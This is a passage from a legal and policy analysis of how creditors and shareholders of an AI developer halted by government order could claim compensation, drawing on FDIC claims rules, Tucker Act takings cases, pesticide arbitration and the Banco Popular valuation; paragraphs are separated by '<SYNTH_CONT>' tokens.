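Under the finance law, the FDIC first decides how much a claimant should get, and a court can then decide again. That process is designed for a failed company run by a receiver. A halted developer that stays solvent has no receiver, so Congress would have to give the job to another body, preferably not the department that ordered the halt. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a developer challenge the halt in court but creates no process for deciding claims for money.

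### The FDIC's timetable

Under section 5390(a) of the U.S. Code, the FDIC must promptly publish a notice asking creditors to submit their claims with proof by a deadline at least 90 days away. The FDIC repeats the notice after one month and again after two, and mails it to every creditor in the company's records. It must reject late claims, except those from creditors who did not hear about the receivership in time.

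The FDIC has 180 days from the filing of a claim to allow or reject it, unless the creditor agrees in writing to a longer period. If it does not answer in time, the claim counts as rejected. The creditor then has 60 days to sue in the federal court for the district where the company has its main place of business, and loses the claim if it misses that deadline. A creditor that files on the 90th day and hears nothing cannot sue until about day 270. Treating silence as rejection stops the FDIC from delaying a lawsuit indefinitely, but the creditor may go to court without knowing what was wrong with its claim.

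Secured creditors can ask for a faster decision if they allege that the ordinary process would cause them irreparable injury. The FDIC then has 90 days to decide the claim or send it back to the ordinary process, and the creditor has 30 days to sue. This would suit a lender whose collateral is ageing chips. A small supplier with no collateral cannot use this faster process, even if it will run out of cash in six weeks.

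Creditors with proven claims may also have to wait for their money. The FDIC can pay part of a proven claim whenever it chooses. It cannot pay interest for the period after the takeover until it has repaid the principal of every creditor's claim.

### Suing the government for a taking

If a halting statute had no claims process, a developer would have to rely on the Tucker Act, which gives it six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A judge would decide the case without a jury, and either side could appeal to the Federal Circuit. Compensation for a taking includes interest from the date of the taking, so delay costs the government money, but the interest is little help to a company that closes before it is paid. At 5% simple interest, a $10 billion award would grow by $3 billion over six years.

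Large cases often take years. Starr, the AIG shareholder, sued in 2011, got a trial judgment in 2015 and lost on appeal in 2017. By August 2024, the landlords who sued over the 2020 eviction ban had won only the right to continue their case. A developer that had already asked another court to cancel the halt might wait even longer, because federal law normally bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a new case while the claimant's earlier suit over the same facts is pending elsewhere.

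Suing for money later is usually the only option. In the pesticide case, Monsanto persuaded a district court to permanently block parts of the law. The court thought the Tucker Act was inadequate, partly because Monsanto would have to claim compensation again and again (Environmental Law Reporter, *Monsanto Co. v. Acting Adm'r, EPA*). The Supreme Court reversed because Congress had not clearly ruled out claims under the Tucker Act (Environmental Law Reporter, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co*). The Constitution requires government to pay for a taking, but not beforehand. A developer that expected to lose its lead over rivals would therefore also have to sue for compensation later, unless it could show that the halt was unlawful for some other reason.

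### Why a statute should have its own procedure

The pesticide law also had its own claims process. A company that relied on a competitor's data to register a product had to offer to pay the competitor, and an arbitrator set the amount if the two could not agree. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the owner of the data must go through arbitration before suing the government for any shortfall.

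The U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on the arbitration itself until the following year, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*. According to the Court, one company, Stauffer, had gone to arbitration and complained that the award was too low. The companies argued that the Constitution entitled them to a decision by a court. The Court rejected that argument and allowed Congress to choose binding arbitration with only limited court review.

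In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Massachusetts tobacco law that had no comparable process. Musser attributes the result to the companies having no way to obtain compensation, and advises legislators to provide one in AI laws that might take trade secrets.

A federal halting law would be safer than the Massachusetts law even without its own process for deciding claims, because the Tucker Act covers claims against the United States but not claims against a state. The lesson of *Philip Morris* matters most to states that want to halt models themselves. For Congress, the main benefits of including a process would be speed and fewer disputes over the amount, since Musser expects courts to be less willing to second-guess an arbitrator's figure.

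Pesticide arbitrators decided what one company owed another, but arbitrators handling claims over a halted AI developer would decide what the government owed. The Supreme Court held in 1893 that courts, not Congress, have the final say on how much compensation the Constitution requires. Congress could therefore require arbitration as the first step for a constitutional claim, but it probably could not make the arbitrator's decision final.

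### How Europe checked the guarantee after Banco Popular

The European Union has its own no-worse-off guarantee for banks, which covers shareholders as well as creditors. Unlike their American counterparts, European officials have had to apply it. On June 7, 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, arranged the sale of Spain's Banco Popular to Santander for €1. Shareholders and subordinated bondholders lost their entire investment, but no other creditors lost money.

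The Board then needed an independent valuer to estimate what those investors would have received in an ordinary Spanish insolvency. Two weeks before the sale, it had hired the accounting firm Deloitte from six firms with which it already had framework contracts. According to the Single Resolution Board (2020), Deloitte could use only facts that someone could reasonably have known on the day of the sale, and had to ignore any public rescue money. It assumed that a liquidator would sell the bank's €126.3 billion of assets over 18 months, three years or seven years, and estimated a worst and a best case for each.

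| Length of liquidation | Amount recovered | Ordinary unsecured creditors' loss | Shareholders' and subordinated bondholders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | €95.1bn to €99.3bn | 54% to 33% | 100% |
| 3 years | €97.6bn to €101.5bn | 44% to 24% | 100% |
| 7 years | €100.5bn to €104.1bn | 33% to 13% | 100% |

The investors would have received nothing in any of the six cases, so the Board owed them nothing. In the best case, ordinary creditors would have been only €3.3 billion short. If the assets had fetched about 3% more than Deloitte estimated, those creditors would have recovered everything, and any further money would have gone to the creditors below them. However, Deloitte left out the economic damage from liquidating one of Spain's main banks. Counting it would have lowered the recoveries, but the US finance rule does not settle whether a valuer should count such damage.

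Deloitte reported in June 2018. The Board published the report with a few redactions, announced that it expected to pay nothing, and received 2,856 submissions from investors. Some of them attacked Deloitte's independence:

- The Board had chosen and paid the valuer, and would have had to pay any compensation from a fund it managed.
- Deloitte had audited Santander in the past, and Spain's audit regulator had fined it €1 million over Santander's 2011 accounts.
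- After the sale, Santander hired Deloitte to help integrate Banco Popular and to organise information about claims against the bank.
- Deloitte had also carried out the valuation that guided the sale, which included an early estimate of what investors would get in an insolvency.

The Board replied that the rules required a valuer to be independent of public authorities and the failed bank, but did not require anyone to check its independence from possible buyers. It added that the valuation could not hurt Santander, because any compensation would come from the Board's fund. This is a reasonable answer to the complaints about Santander, but it makes the first complaint more serious, because the Board had picked the valuer and was the only party opposite the claimants with money at stake.

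The Board asked Deloitte to respond to the investors' criticisms of its own report. Deloitte stood by its conclusions in December 2019, and the Board made its decision final in March 2020. In November 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed six lawsuits, in its first ruling on a decision of this kind. It rejected the challenges to Deloitte's independence and found no manifest errors in the valuation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Resolution of Banco Popular* (2023). Manifest error is hard to prove because EU judges review complex economic assessments only to a limited extent (General Court of the European Union, 2023). An American district court, by contrast, would owe the FDIC's decision no deference.

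Nobody appealed those six rulings, and the EU's highest court confirmed the dismissal of a seventh case, according to the Single Resolution Board's *Final Annual Accounts 2025* (2026). Investors had waited almost six and a half years after the sale for the General Court to rule. The Board was not much faster in its second case, which involved two subsidiaries of the Russian bank Sberbank. It dealt with the subsidiaries in March 2022, decided on compensation in December 2024, and has since faced two lawsuits over that decision.

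### Choosing the valuer in advance

An AI statute could require the government to keep a list of approved valuers. The EU banking regulator's handbook for authorities that wind up banks covers framework contracts and procedures for managing conflicts of interest (EBA, 2024), but its tests of independence concern only the public authority and the failed company. For AI, Congress should also require valuers to be independent of rival developers, large suppliers and likely buyers of the weights, since a company like Google could be all three. A judge could then choose a firm from the list on the day of the halt, so that the body that pays does not also pick the valuer.

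Perhaps few large accounting firms are free of such ties. If every firm on the list has to withdraw after a halt, the tests are too strict or the list is too short. Bias would take longer to detect, but one sign of it would be courts repeatedly raising the valuers' figures and almost never lowering them.

### Interim payments

A full valuation may take a year, but a valuer can often set a safe minimum much sooner. In the earlier example, unsecured creditors would have received 61 cents on the dollar in a liquidation with the weights sealed, and the halted company has enough left to pay 36. Suppose the valuer is confident within a month that the right figure is at least 50 cents. The receiver could then pay 36 cents and the government another 14. A supplier owed $2 million would have $1 million within weeks and could expect about $200,000 more later.

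Congress should make interim payments compulsory for small claims, because the finance law leaves early payment to the receiver's discretion. It could ask large creditors for security in case they have to repay some of the money. Bankruptcies among suppliers with valid claims would be a sign that the payments were too small or too slow. If final valuations were often lower than the interim payments, the valuers' minimum figures would be too high.

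### Evidence too dangerous to publish

If the statute values a company as though buyers knew about the danger, the technical evidence could greatly affect how much shareholders receive. In the earlier example, the danger reduced their claim from $300 billion to $100 billion. Shareholders would want to test the evidence, but a report on a model's weaknesses might teach people how to exploit them.

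The Single Resolution Board had a milder version of this problem. Deloitte's report estimated the cost of lawsuits against Banco Popular, and publishing those estimates could have weakened the bank's defence, so the Board removed some individual figures and left the totals. Totals would not be enough for an AI developer's shareholders, who would need to know whether the danger was real. It would be better to let lawyers and engineers with security clearance examine the evidence in a closed hearing on behalf of each group of claimants.

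Congress should also decide who loses if the evidence is too secret even for cleared representatives to see. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered a contract dispute over a stealth aircraft in which state secrets prevented a fair trial of one issue, and it left both sides where they were. Under that approach, an unpaid claimant would stay unpaid. A statute could instead bar officials from reducing a payment because of a danger that no cleared representative had been able to examine. The hearings would be too open if dangerous methods leaked, and too closed if officials kept winning large reductions while the claimants' experts reported that they had not seen the underlying tests.

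### Short halts

Valuing the losses from a short halt may cost more than it is worth, so a statute that covers lost earnings could exclude the first 30 days. The government would then have owed nothing under the statute for the 18-day halt of June 2026. The exclusion should apply to long halts too. If a developer loses $50 million a day and the government must pay for the whole period once a halt passes 30 days, the government's bill jumps from zero to $1.55 billion on day 31. Officials would have a strong reason to lift the order on day 30 and issue another a week later. If the first 30 days are never covered, the bill on day 31 is only $50 million.

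The statute should also add up all the days in a year on which officials halted the same model. Officials would be avoiding the rule if many of their orders ended just before the limit, or if they replaced one long order with several short ones against closely related models.

### When officials lift the order

A halt that looked permanent may end after the government has paid. In the earlier example, the unsecured creditors are owed $33 billion. They have received $12 billion from the company and an $8 billion top-up from the government, so they are still $13 billion short. If officials then release the weights, the receiver can sell them, and the statute must specify whether the government gets its $8 billion back.

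| Weights released after | Sale price | Rule | Creditors receive | Government recovers | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $28bn | No repayment | $13bn | $0 | $15bn |
| 6 months | $28bn | Creditors first | $13bn | $8bn | $7bn |
| 1 year | $14bn | Creditors first | $13bn | $1bn | $0 |
| 1 year | $14bn | Government first | $6bn | $8bn | $0 |

Without a repayment rule, the public would in effect give the shareholders $8 billion after a six-month halt. Paying creditors first and the government second avoids that and still lets creditors recover as much as possible. There is a case for letting shareholders keep the money if the halt was a mistake officials could have avoided.

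Any adjustment creates a chance to profit from inside knowledge. Someone who knew a release was coming could buy claims cheaply from desperate suppliers. The statute could require buyers to register their purchases, and heavy trading shortly before an announcement would be a warning sign.

### Whether accepting payment ends the right to sue

The government will want claimants who take its money to give up their lawsuits, as the energy companies did when they settled with Germany over its nuclear phase-out. That is fair for a final payment but would be unfair for an interim one, because a supplier that cannot pay next week's wages would agree to almost any terms.

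Congress could offer small claimants quick payment in full in return for a promise not to sue. Large investors could still sue for a taking after completing the claims process, as in *Monsanto*, and the court would deduct what they had already received. If nearly all the small claimants accepted and the few who refused won far more in court, the offers would be too low. If most of the large investors took the money and sued anyway, the government would have paid them sooner but avoided few trials.
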